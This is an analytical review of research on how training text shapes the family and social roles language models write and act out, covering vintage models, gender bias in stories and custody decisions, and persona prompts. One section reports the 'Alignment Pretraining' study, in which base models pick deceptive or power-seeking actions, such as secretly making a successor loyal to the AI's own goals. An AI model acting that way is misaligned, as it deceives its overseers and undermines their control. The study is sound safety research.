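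The extra text made no difference to how well the model knew courtesy names, which educated people in imperial China had besides their given names. When Liu asked multiple-choice questions with four options about the courtesy names of people born after 1840, both models were right 34 per cent of the time. This may be because court records seldom give courtesy names, though models of this size also did poorly on people born in the eighteenth century. If the records are the reason, a model can learn a good deal about a period's events from official text but almost nothing about what people called one another. A model trained on patents and case law would presumably learn little about how a mother talks to her child.

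Talkie's answers about marriage and family can differ sharply from a current assistant's. Yakura and colleagues wanted to see how people today react to a model with views from the past, so they had Talkie and GPT-5.5 complete twelve statements adapted from old opinion surveys. The topics included paid work for married women, contraception, the physical punishment of children, interracial marriage and women in high political office. The two models gave opposing answers on ten of the twelve. Talkie's completions described striking a misbehaving child as "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse" and interracial marriage as "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

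The answer on physically punishing children is less settled than it looks, because Yakura and colleagues chose one of 25 answers to represent each model, and on this statement the answers were divided. The statements were also selected because they are contested, so ten out of twelve doesn't estimate how far the models disagree about morals in general. Eight of the statements come from Gallup polls first taken between 1936 and 1969. Talkie's answer matched the direction of public opinion on five of them, and tossing a coin would match four on average. Opinion may have changed between Talkie's training text and the later polls, but the comparison gives little reason to treat the model as a sample of what people thought in 1930.

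Some of what Talkie's chat version says about duties may come from its post-training. According to The Decoder, the developers taught it to converse using etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and collections of fables, and then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its replies. Etiquette manuals largely describe what hosts, guests, husbands and wives owe one another, so they could make the model state those duties more firmly than the rest of its corpus would. Grading by a modern model could have the opposite effect. To keep modern influence out of TypewriterLM's answers at this stage, Luo and colleagues limited every answer in its post-training to words from one old source passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this".

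The best evidence on views of social standing comes from the Polish models. When Kocur gave them the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the 107-million-parameter model continued with a stock figure of the hostile press, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for communal office. This is a complete social role, with an occupation, expectations and a sanction, and it must have come from the old text, since the model had almost nothing else to learn from. But the prompt made such a continuation likely. Kocur also gave the largest model 2,577 neutral openings, and 12 per cent of the continuations mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur judged 32 of these passages and found 3 prejudiced, which is too few for a reliable rate. Liu warns users that Lüshi-1840 reproduces its sources' views on gender and social hierarchy, but gives no measurements to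 support this.

The models also fill gaps with relationships from their training text. Kocur asked the largest Polish model when Poland joined the European Union. It answered 1669, as if the EU were a dynastic union.

### Asking a modern model to play the past

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested whether a current assistant can write like someone from the 1910s when asked, which would be much cheaper than training a model on period text. They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date and asked it to continue. A classifier trained to date prose mostly placed the results about a century too late, and showing GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one didn't help. A far smaller model they trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 matched the period closely, although its continuations made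 less sense.

Fine-tuning worked better than prompting. After fine-tuning on about two thousand old passages, GPT-4o-mini produced text that the classifier dated much as it dated real prose from the period. Another test used copies of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on about 200 passages each. Human experts saw four answers to a question and had to pick the one from a real book. They chose the real answer 56 per cent of the time, the fine-tuned model's 30 per cent and GPT-4o's 10 per cent.

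Kocur ran a similar test on spelling, which can be scored without a judge. Two modern Polish base models were told that they were continuing a 1905 newspaper, but they still used the modern form in over 96 per cent of the words that were spelled differently then. When they were given four genuine passages in the old spelling, this share fell to 45 per cent for one model and 77 per cent for the other. With the same passages, it fell to 3 per cent or less for Kocur's two larger models.

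Frontier models have since become much better at this. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. Some ask for a line of dialogue from a character in a novel, which requires knowing the period's manners, such as how young people spoke to their parents. On the writing questions, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra 71.4, on a scale where genuine answers from the period average 90. GPT-4o scored 26.0 and Talkie's chat version 32.9. When asked for prose from a particular year, GPT-6 Astra usually came within about four years of it.

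The remaining errors are often about roles. Frontier models exaggerate how the old text differs from present-day norms, so characters say "thee" and "thou" where they shouldn't, and women can become excessively pious. Such a model may give a mother from 1884 the right vocabulary for the year but still write her as a modern reader imagines a Victorian mother.

*Chronologic* includes one comparison that better isolates the effect of the training text. Talkie's developers trained a second model with the same design and training budget on modern web text. Underwood and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the authentic answer to a question and to several wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie rated the authentic answer most probable on 39.5 per cent of the fill-in-the-gap questions, and the modern model did so on 18.2 per cent. On questions that asked for a passage of writing,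 the figures were 24.9 and 13.6 per cent. The training text therefore changes what writing a model treats as probable. But a modern model assigns a low probability to long answers in an old style whatever their content, so these figures mix the effects of period style and period opinion.

Even if a modern model played a role perfectly, researchers couldn't tell from its performance where the role came from. Its corpus contains Victorian novels and also a century of criticism, screenplays and forum arguments about them, and a given line could have come from any of these. A vintage model's corpus lacks most of that later material. Researchers who control the corpus can also run experiments that can't be imitated by prompting. In their 2025 paper, Underwood and colleagues give the example of the "New Woman" novels, which may have changed attitudes to marriage in the early twentieth century.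 Researchers could train one model with those novels and one without them, then compare what the two write about marriage.

### Stories about AI systems

"AI assistant" is also a role, and people have written about it in everything from science fiction to research papers about scheming machines. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied this writing in the training text, on a far larger scale than the experiments on family roles did. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens using roughly 20,000 hours of H100 chip time.

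One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out documents about AI and stories about evil non-human minds, which made up about 9 per cent of the pretraining data, and replaced them with other documents. The remaining two models were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, which other language models wrote as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly when the stakes were high, and the other's showed them behaving well.

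The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one of them, an AI system is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the system's own. With prompts such as "You are an AI assistant", the base models chose the misaligned action, the one that deceives people or gains power at their expense, this often:

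| Training text | Scenarios that the synthetic documents covered | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The held-out column is more informative. For each scenario in the first column, the researchers had generated thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations, so a low score there could mean that the model had seen something close to the answer in training. They generated no documents for the 1,503 held-out scenarios, and the good stories still reduced misaligned choices from 40 to 6 per cent. But the held-out scenarios share the two-option format and the subject of AI safety, so the result shows transfer between similar situations.

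The bad stories had a much weaker effect, and none on the held-out scenarios. A model that guessed between two options would be misaligned half the time, so a score near 50 per cent, such as the 51 per cent here, may reflect little preference either way. Guessing can't explain the scores of 6 and 9 per cent. Tice and colleagues see their results as evidence of a self-fulfilling effect, in which a model learns from its corpus how AI systems behave and then behaves that way. Their evidence is strong for good behaviour but only modest for bad behaviour, where it rests mostly on the improvement after filtering.

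All four models then went through the same post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. Under a prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action in 34 per cent of the covered scenarios, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on good stories, so the difference between them persisted. But the model trained on bad stories chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues mention, as a possible explanation, that bad behaviour is easier to train away when a model's earlier training included many examples of it. If so, a developer can't predict an assistant's conduct just by counting the good and bad examples in its corpus.

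Adding the good stories only in the last tenth of base-model training captured most of the benefit, and the method lowered scores on seven tests of general ability by at most 4 percentage points on average. The stories had a much bigger effect than sixty years of novels had on Llama's portrayal of chief executives. They were also much more concentrated than ordinary writing about human roles, since nobody has written thousands of documents in which mothers face the same dilemma and all resolve it the same way.

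Agents' own posts can become part of this literature. Developers may collect Moltbook threads from the web to train later models, and an agent that posts about its sister adds an example of what AI agents do. To measure the effect of such posts, a researcher would need to train one model on them and another on an equal amount of human forum text. Otherwise, a shift towards chatty, familiar language could come from forum writing in general.

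### From corpora to populations, and from answers to conduct

A change in a model's answers is evidence about its training text, which is a poor guide to the people of the time. In the answers of the Llama model fine-tuned on 1950s novels, 28 per cent of the mathematicians were Black and 20 per cent were white, which does not match mathematics departments in 1955. In the 2010s model, the figures were 6 and 10 per cent. The novels were also bestsellers written mostly by white men.

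Older collections have different gaps. Yakura and colleagues stress that some people were more able than others to write, publish and preserve texts, and they describe a vintage model as an extension of what people wrote and libraries kept. A nursemaid who never wrote a letter, for example, appears in the corpus only as her employers described her. Librarians' choices also matter, since nearly four fifths of the text behind the Polish models comes from one digital library in Kraków.

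Larger models are better at keeping a role consistent, which also makes it harder to isolate the effect of the training text. Kocur trained all three Polish models on the same text, so differences between them come from size. In a sample of narrative prose, the 107-million-parameter model lost track of the scene within four lines, and a count turned into a mayor. The 349-million-parameter model kept the scene together, but a servant came in before knocking and one character changed the form of address in the middle of a speech. Both models made errors in social roles that can't be attributed to the corpus. Talkie and GPT-5.5 also differ in size, style and post-training, so the date of their text may not be the only reason they disagree about marriage.

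Most of these experiments also only have a model produce a sentence or choose between two options. A model that completes a sentence with "my wife" has described a role, but this doesn't show whether an agent built on that model would leave the housework to whichever agent was called the wife. The agent's behavior could differ from the model's description, since people's statements about housework are a poor guide to who does it. Even in the scenarios in *Alignment Pretraining*, the model only picks an action from a list, with no consequences and no one to object.

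Vintage models currently make poor agents. Talkie loses coherence in long conversations, and the Polish models can take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, often too few for a persona prompt and a day's notes. Yakura and colleagues sketch an experiment in which many agents from one period live together and enforce that period's norms through observation, gossip and sanctions. This would be harder to control than a questionnaire, because no one can fix in advance what the agents will say to one another, but it would test whether roles learned from old text affect how agents treat each other.

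## What current models write and decide about families

Vintage models suggest how old text affects the families a model writes about, but people who want a bedtime story or advice about a divorce mostly ask a current assistant. Researchers have two ways of measuring what such a model has learned about family roles. In an explicit measure, they ask it directly, for example, who usually looks after elderly parents in Kenya. In an implicit measure, they give it a different task, such as writing a script about a Kenyan looking after an elderly parent, and record whether it makes the caregiver a man or a woman.

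Both terms come from psychology, where explicit measures record the beliefs people state and implicit measures record associations that show in their behavior. With a language model, both measures consist of text, so a difference between them is a difference between two tasks and doesn't necessarily mean that the model has a hidden belief. Most of the models in the studies below came out in 2024 or 2025, and the newest assistants may behave differently.

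### Who does the housework

Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, used both measures and ran a survey for comparison. They used Facebook to recruit 260 adults in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States. Each respondent rated who most often fills 22 roles in their country (12 occupations and 10 household tasks), from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women). The respondents were younger, more urban and better educated than the general population, and they reported what they thought other people do. Still, in eight comparisons with outside surveys of household tasks, the correlation was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

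The researchers then tested eight models on the same roles: GPT-5.1, four open general-purpose models, and one model each adapted for India, Kenya and Nigeria. For the explicit measure, the model answered the survey question in a sentence or two. For the implicit measure, it wrote a piece such as a film script or podcast in which, for example, "an Indian person" did the task. The prompt never mentioned gender. A male protagonist scored −2, a female one scored +2, and a story that left the protagonist's gender unclear scored 0.

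The direct answers followed the survey well, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five general-purpose models. The stories followed it less well, and their scores were 0.72 points closer to the male end (95 per cent confidence interval 0.34 to 1.10). These are the scores for the household tasks, averaged over all eight models:

| Household task | Direct answer | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Daily purchases | +1.75 | +0.47 |
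| Caring for the elderly | +1.58 | +0.28 |
| Grocery shopping | +1.57 | −0.01 |
| Educating children | +1.41 | −0.06 |
| Entertaining guests | +1.34 | −0.08 |
| Playing with children | +1.31 | −0.52 |
| Earning money | −0.67 | −0.22 |
| Large purchases | −0.76 | −0.60 |
| Representing the household in the community | −0.86 | −0.17 |
| Main authority in the household | −1.02 | −0.81 |

In the direct answers, women do the care and the shopping while men earn and decide. In the stories, men do much of the work that the direct answers give to women, and women appear slightly more often as earners and decision-makers. Averaged across the ten tasks and converted to percentages, the share of men rises from 36% in the direct answers to 54% in the stories. So the stories do default to male characters, but the fathers have a less traditional role, playing with the children and doing about half the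 shopping.

The shift depended heavily on the language of the prompt. Over all 22 roles, the share of men rose from 51 per cent in direct answers to 84 per cent in stories when the prompts were in Hindi, from 39 to 72 per cent in Yoruba and from 47 to 62 per cent in Swahili. English prompts about Indians, Kenyans and Nigerians produced only small shifts, which could be chance. But the share of men in the English stories is exactly 51.3 per cent for all four nationalities. That looks like one pooled figure and, if so, it can't show whether naming a nationality changes an English story.

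The wording of the prompts may also matter. The sample Hindi prompt uses *vyakti*, a grammatically masculine word for "person", with a masculine verb form. Grammatical gender can't fully explain the shift, because Yoruba has none and its shift was nearly as large. Hausa showed little shift, but the sample Hausa prompt uses the plural "some Nigerians", and a story about a group scores 0.

*Purdah and Patriarchy* (Rinki, Raj and colleagues, 2025) examined household work in text that mT0-xxl generated in ten South Asian languages. The model dates from 2022, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants. Each prompt described a person by religion (Hindu or Muslim), gender, marital status and number of children, in one of 48 combinations, and asked for the person's daily to-do list, their hobbies and values, or a story about them. Running each prompt 70 times in each language produced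 100,800 entries.

After translating the output into English, the researchers searched it for 923 words that research on South Asia connects with expectations about gender, marriage and parenthood. They pooled all the texts for one kind of person and one task into a document d and calculated

score(d) = Σₜ (count of t in d ÷ number of words in d) × (log((N + 1) ÷ (df(t) + 1)) + 1)

Here t is a word on the list, N is the number of documents and df(t) is the number of documents that contain t. A word therefore adds more to the score if it is common in one document and rare in the others. Among the to-do lists written in Indo-Aryan languages, such as Hindi and Bengali, the women's lists scored 0.307 and the men's 0.043. Words like "clean", "chore" and "housewife" marked the women's lists, while the men's were weakly linked to "responsibility".

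A high score doesn't necessarily mean prejudice, because the list includes favourable words and the formula ignores context. The list also has 230 to 350 words for each type of woman but only 130 to 230 for each type of man. That imbalance is smaller than the sevenfold gap in scores, but a single frequent word such as "housewife", which is very unlikely to appear on a man's list, could account for much of the gap. The prompt also asked what the person "likely does everyday", which is close to an explicit question, so a list full of cleaning may be an accurate answer. Comparing the lists with a time-use survey could settle the matter, but Rinki and colleagues did not do this.

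### Who keeps the children

Some users want models to make decisions about families. Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, gave four models a divorce case from Brno and told them to apply Czech law. The couple have a daughter born in 2013 and a son born in 2016. The wife took parental leave with both and went back to full-time work in 2019. She now takes home 55,000 crowns a month and her husband 59,000. The couple are called Adam and Eve in one version of the case and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other.

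The case ends by giving one parent one of nine problems, such as depression, heroin use, violence towards the children, or moving them to Prague without the other parent's consent. The model had to state what percentage of the time the children should spend with each parent. The researchers ran every combination 20 times and got a usable answer in 2,494 of 2,880 runs. On average, the parent with the problem received these percentages:

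| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Gap added by the names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31 | 35 | 33 | 32 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 49 | 32 | 35 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 38 | 41 | 39 | 42 | 0 |

Eve is both the woman and the parent who stayed at home with the children, so both could contribute to the gap between her and Adam. Parent2 also stayed at home, so subtracting the gap between Parent1 and Parent2 from the gap between Adam and Eve leaves what the names added, shown in the last column. Harašta and colleagues write that every model gave Eve more than the neutral baseline, but Llama gave her slightly less than Parent2. The names may also have added little because a model could guess from the parental leave that Parent2 is the mother. The researchers ran no significance tests.

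Claude's result depends on some very strange answers. When the parent had repeatedly bruised the children, Claude gave Adam an 8 per cent share of the time, each of the neutral parents 3 per cent, and Eve 67 per cent. Eve's share varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 34 points. A recording error could produce such numbers. For violence against the other parent, Eve received 68 per cent and Parent2 received 30, roughly as would happen if the script had saved Adam's share as Eve's. The saved data mostly leave out the models' original wording, so the simplest check would be to run the case again.

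The move to Prague is a more believable example. Gemini gave 74 per cent of the time with the children to a mother who had taken them there, and 33 per cent to a father who had done the same. When neutral labels replaced the names, the figures were 65 and 42 per cent, so more than half of the gap remained. The models did not always favour the mother. Claude gave Eve 5 per cent of the time if she injected heroin, and gave Adam 19 per cent if he did.

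Czech courts are less inclined to divide children's time equally than these models are. In 2024 they gave sole custody to the mother in 64.5 per cent of cases, down from 86.6 per cent in 2012, and custody to both parents in 27.4 per cent, up from 5.2 per cent. When the parent's problem was depression, most of the models' averages were close to an equal split, and Llama's was exactly 50 per cent in every version. The court figures cover all sorts of couples, while the couple the models judged both work full time and live near the school. The models may also be applying legal doctrine, since the Czech Constitutional Court treats alternating care as the default when certain conditions hold.

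### Lone parents and absent fathers

For *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) had ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot complete 96 stories about South Africans, using two openings and twelve names that suggest different communities. In the openings, the character either gets out of bed or collects a school-leaving certificate and can't wait to tell the family. Neither opening mentions race or the parents' marriage.

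In nearly all the stories, fathers are restrained men who nod, smell of engine oil or stay in the shed, while mothers cry, embrace their children and state the story's point. This held whatever community the character's name suggested. But in stories about Black male characters, such as Mthokozisi and Melukuthula, the father had often died or disappeared before the story began. Mthokozisi makes his bed the way his grandmother taught him. Schalk, who has an Afrikaner name, wins a place to study engineering and plans his first year in bullet points.

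McKenna and Tshuma link the missing fathers to decades of policy writing about the breakdown of Black families, which they expect to be well represented in training text. That is plausible, but their study can't test it. The study also doesn't establish how common the pattern is. Two names, two openings and four chatbots make 16 stories, and the study's "frequently" could mean six of them or fourteen. Any count would also need to be compared with one for the 24 stories about Afrikaner men.

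Household surveys would be an imperfect comparison, because they also count a father as absent if he works in another city and sends money home. Even if many South African fathers live apart from their children, stories in which they die could still give a false picture.

The stories in the South Asian study also portrayed marriage favorably. Words such as "love" and "happy" stood out for married Hindu men, "lonely" for single men, "fight" for divorced men and "isolate" for single Muslim mothers. The number of children made little consistent difference. In the Indo-Aryan to-do lists, people without children scored 0.181 and people with many scored 0.179. But the word list may have missed some of the stigma. One Telugu text said that a divorced, childless Muslim man could be expected to have few interests, but the list had no terms for prejudice against childless men because the literature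 used to build it didn't describe any such prejudice.

### Why answers and stories differ

The gap may exist because post-training corrects stated opinions more than narrative habits. Raters can easily spot an offensive generalisation about Black fathers in a model's reply, but a single story about a boy whose father has died looks harmless, and they would have to read many such stories to notice the pattern.

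Some experiments on other stereotypes support this account. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports that more post-training, which it calls "alignment training", reduced explicit bias in two small Llama models, almost to zero in the larger one, while implicit bias stayed about the same. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B, which had the same pretraining. Post-training cut explicit racial bias from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent. In an implicit test, the model matched the words "black" and "white" with negative things. An unbiased model would score about 50 per cent, but post-training raised the score from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent. The post-trained model seemed to read the two words as colours. When the prompts used names that suggest race, its implicit score fell to 38.5 per cent. So post-training also changed implicit bias scores, and whether they rose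 or fell depended on whether the model connected the task with race.

The other account is that the two tasks measure different things. A survey answer summarises a population, while a story is about one person and follows the conventions of its genre. Someone can truthfully say that women do most of the shopping in Nigeria and then write a comedy about a man lost in a market. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), which compares seven types of task for the same identity groups, also finds that stereotyping depends on the task. Kazemi and colleagues point out that about three quarters of film and television characters are male, and that the male share in the models' stories, 66 per cent across all roles, is closer to this than the share in their direct answers. But the film and television figure covers all characters and doesn't show who does the shopping on screen.

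The first account doesn't fit the housework answers well. The models said plainly that women do the shopping, as the human respondents did. If post-training had taught them to avoid stating stereotypes, they should have answered that men and women share it. The prompt did tell them not to refuse or say "it depends", which may have overridden some learned caution.

Kazemi and colleagues also tried adding instructions to the story prompts. When GPT-5.1 was told not to default to a male protagonist, it overcorrected towards women, and its correlation with the local surveys fell from 0.45 to −0.09. Telling the models to match the real demographics of the role didn't reliably improve any of them, although they could describe those demographics fairly well when asked.

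Further training can probably change a model's narrative habits if the training examples differ from those habits. UlizaLlama3, adapted for Kenya, was the only model whose stories moved towards women, by 0.26 points. Its developers had trained it further on conversations dominated by pregnant women and new mothers. N-ATLaS, adapted for Nigeria from the same family of Llama models, moved 0.75 points towards men. The comparison is imperfect because UlizaLlama3 wrote in Swahili and N-ATLaS in Hausa and Yoruba.

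Researchers could separate the two accounts by giving both tasks to the base and post-trained versions of one model, as *Aligned but Blind* did for race. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so it would need a half-completed survey form and the opening lines of a script to complete. Its answers and stories should agree fairly well with each other if post-training causes the gap, but should show much the same gap if the tasks measure different things.

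Having the survey respondents write scripts would also help. If people who say that women do the shopping also write stories in which men do it, the models are reproducing a human inconsistency. Replacing the film script with a diary entry would show how much of that inconsistency comes from the genre.

### How one kind of family becomes the default

A training corpus can contain every kind of family and still make one the default. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) examined 30.9 billion web documents from two public pretraining collections and could infer a region from the web address for about a quarter of them. Every region had some documents on every cultural topic in the audit, but the amounts differed between regions by a factor of more than 100. Across pairs of language and country, the range was far wider, from 1.33 billion documents in British English to 546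 in Chichewa from Malawi. A web address doesn't reveal who wrote a page, and for a third of these pairs, more than half the documents came from a single site.

The imbalance between languages and regions is also large. *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models* (2025) puts English at about 46 per cent of Common Crawl, a web archive that supplies much training text, and Russian, the next most common language, at 6 per cent. *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that North America and Western Europe have a large share of the Wikipedia articles tagged with a location, while much of Africa has few.

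Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine tenths of the family stories in a corpus come from places where 5 per cent of fictional households include grandparents or uncles, and one tenth come from places where 60 per cent do. If a prompt gives no clue about the place, then by the earlier formula for guessing a speaker, the model should write such a household with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.105, or in about one story in ten.

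The way a program picks words can reduce it further. Many programs use a setting called temperature, and a temperature below 1 makes likely words even likelier. If a single word decides between two kinds of household, and one of them has probability p, a temperature of T changes that probability to

p^(1/T) ÷ (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At a temperature of 0.3, which Kazemi and colleagues used for their stories, a 0.105 probability of an extended family falls to less than 0.001. The same setting would turn a 60 per cent preference for male protagonists into 79 per cent. Some of the shift toward male protagonists may therefore come from the sampling, which exaggerates a modest preference that the model learned.

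Information about the user or the place can change the default. When McKenna and Tshuma gave ChatGPT the name Sioux McKenna, it described her in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When McKenna was logged in to her own account, the same prompt produced a researcher in the South African town of Makhanda, drinking rooibos tea. But naming a country may also lead a model to draw on what outsiders have written about it, since an English corpus may well hold more reports about African families than letters between their members.

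Researchers who want to find a model's default also have to avoid suggesting one. *Knowledge Distillation from Large Language Models for Household Energy Modeling* (2025) describes a prompt that asked for typical families in six countries, including India and Sweden, and listed nuclear, extended and joint families. If the model answered with a joint family for India, that would show it can match a family type to a country, but not what it would write without the list.

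Building a model outside the West doesn't necessarily change its default values. *Computational Orientalism* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which six models made for Indian languages matched Indian values no better than Western models did. The average American survey respondent matched Indian values more closely than any of the six. The paper suggests that where a model is built matters only if its training text is largely separate from Western text, which is impossible for a model that has to know English.

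Training on more text from a culture may not be enough either. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) found that models struggled in Arabic even with some names that appear often in training text. It traced part of the problem to Arabic words with several meanings and to the way models split words into tokens.

### Where models depart from human patterns

Models' answers sometimes differ from the views of the people they are supposed to describe or advise. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or an eldest child's wish to move abroad. The prompts represented users in ten countries. Two other models rated the 840 answers from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first), and Jeripity Venkata compared the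 ratings with World Values Survey answers from those countries.

The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was 1.85 points on whether a woman should keep her career after marriage and about 1.8 on arranged marriage. On workplace questions, the models' advice was slightly more deferential than the survey answers and tended to warn users against challenging a manager.

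The size of these gaps is uncertain. The benchmark for arranged marriage was a survey item on divorce, and one point on the advice rating may not equal one point on the survey scale. The two models that rated the advice also agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.58. The gaps also concern advice, which can differ from how a model describes local attitudes. A model could advise a Nigerian woman that she may keep her job and still correctly report that many of her neighbours would disapprove.

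In Japan, the exception, the models' advice was 0.43 points more group-minded than the survey answers. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to outdated stereotypes of Japan in the training text. With the user's country unchanged, switching the prompt from English to the local language made Claude's advice more group-minded and Gemini's more individualist, so the results don't fit a simple rule that prompting in a language shifts advice toward its culture's values.

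Models can also get the make-up of a population wrong. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all four models it tested gave invented people a minority sexual orientation more often than real statistics would predict. Post-training that encourages variety might cause this, and so might the amount people write about the subject. A researcher who used such profiles to fill a simulated town would start with the wrong mix of couples.

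## How persona prompts assign a role, and how far the role holds

A researcher filling a simulated town can use persona prompts to decide who is married, who has children and who runs the shop, rather than accept the model's default families. *Towards a Design Guideline for RPA Evaluation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 122 papers on role-playing agents and found six kinds of information in the personas: demographic details, personality, beliefs, skills, past activities and social relationships. Some personas were a single sentence, while others contained a two-hour interview.

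### What the prompt states and what the model adds

Suppose the prompt is "You are a 38-year-old mother of two." In the mixture formula, this line gives more weight to speakers who might fit the description. The model then has to write as one of them, and the prompt settles very little about her:

| | Stated | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 38 | What she remembers from her youth |
| Children | Two | Their names, ages and health, and whether they live with her |
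| Partner | Nothing | A husband, a wife, an ex or nobody |
| Work | Nothing | Her job, hours and income |
| Place | Nothing | Country, language and housing |
| Conduct | Nothing | Who cooks, who gets up at night, how she speaks to a teacher |

The model fills gaps in a persona prompt with what it learned from its corpus and in post-training. If the prompt describes a woman with two children, and the model follows the answers that models give when asked directly about households, she'll also do the shopping and look after her own parents. She may have a husband in some runs and not in others, but once the agent saves "my husband is at work" to a memory file, he becomes as much a part of the prompt as the children.

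An experimenter who sees this agent cook every evening therefore can't tell whether the word "mother" caused it. A matching run with "a 38-year-old father of two" would help. The prompt also mentions two children but doesn't create them. Unless the simulation includes agents or objects that represent them, the mother can talk about her children but can't neglect them, and no child expects anything of her.

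Many researchers have a model write a persona's details in advance. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) contrasts this with older simulations, whose designers drew ages and incomes from census data so that the totals matched a real population. It warns that simulated agents often reflect the biases of a model's training data instead. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes a way to look for such biases by having five models write personas from the answers to a personality questionnaire and then examining the demographic details the models add.

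Model-written personas also tend to be cheerful. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) cites an analysis that found almost no words in them for "life challenges, social difficulties, or negative experiences". A mother among these personas is unlikely to have debts or a bitter divorce, though either would affect how she runs her household. According to the paper, base models don't share this bias, but its own comparison tests how well models predict Reddit posts, which is only indirect evidence about the personas they would write.

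### Memory files and the repeated cue

A persona file such as SOUL.md works only while it is in the prompt. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the software must resend the whole text for each reply. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied what happens when the software sends the conversation without the persona.

In February 2026 an agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and a customised OpenClaw, answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as someone else and denied that it could reach the user on Discord, where they were talking. This happened because the software sent the persona when a session began but not when it resumed. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that "heartbeats", automatic messages that prompt the agent at intervals, had gradually displaced the persona. But 46 tests with the persona in place, including a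 replay of the original conversation, produced no failures.

Fraile Navarro then deliberately varied when the software sent the persona. When it sent the persona on every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. When it sent the persona only at the start and between 1 and 15 heartbeats followed, 37 of 40 sessions failed, and in 31 of them the agent treated Paul as another party. Sessions with 15 heartbeats failed no more often than sessions with one. When a conversation with a person, rich in details about Paul, replaced the heartbeats, none of 20 agents lost the identity. Restoring the persona also restored the identity in all ten sessions that tested this. Conversation can evidently maintain a role for a while after the prompt is gone, but not reliably.

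The change could be hard to notice. When the user contradicted the agent, as in the original incident, 13 of the 37 affected sessions returned to normal conversation. Fraile Navarro asked such recovered agents in a larger replication, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents that still had the persona. These counts use a coding scheme devised after the coders disagreed, but the original scheme gave a similar contrast, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17. In a simulated family, an agent might likewise keep chatting pleasantly about Leo's fever after it has stopped speaking as his mother.

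The agents that lost the Paul persona called themselves Claude. The software's own instructions, which ran to more than 27,000 characters, were still in the prompt and may have supplied that identity, so the result doesn't establish that post-training pulled the agents back to their default character. OpenClaw has since begun sending the persona on every turn by default.

### Leaders, followers and pronouns

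A fairly easy test of a role is whether the agent keeps its name, and a harder one is whether it shows, without being told to, the habits of people in that position. In human groups, leaders say "we" more often and "I" less often than other members, probably without noticing.

In *Are Human Interactions Replicable by Generative Agents?*, Deng and Mihalcea (2025) repeated a human group experiment with AI agents. They used 41 groups of four, as in the original, and made one agent in each group the leader, with authority over the final decision. The agents ranked ways to improve a company's customer service, first alone and then over three rounds of discussion. Each model performed the task with four persona prompts from earlier research, such as "Speak exactly like" followed by the persona.

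The test covered 16 combinations of model and prompt, using the largest models from four families. The human pattern for "I" appeared in three combinations, all with GPT-4o, and the human pattern for "we" appeared in none. In Llama 3.1 405B, the leaders used "I" 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points more than the others did. Giving GPT-4o agents time to reflect and plan reversed the pattern for "I" under all four prompts.

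Some models could describe how leaders and subordinates differ in their use of "I" without showing that difference when they played the roles. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered all six versions of a question about which group says "I" more, but its agents didn't follow the pattern under any of the four prompts.

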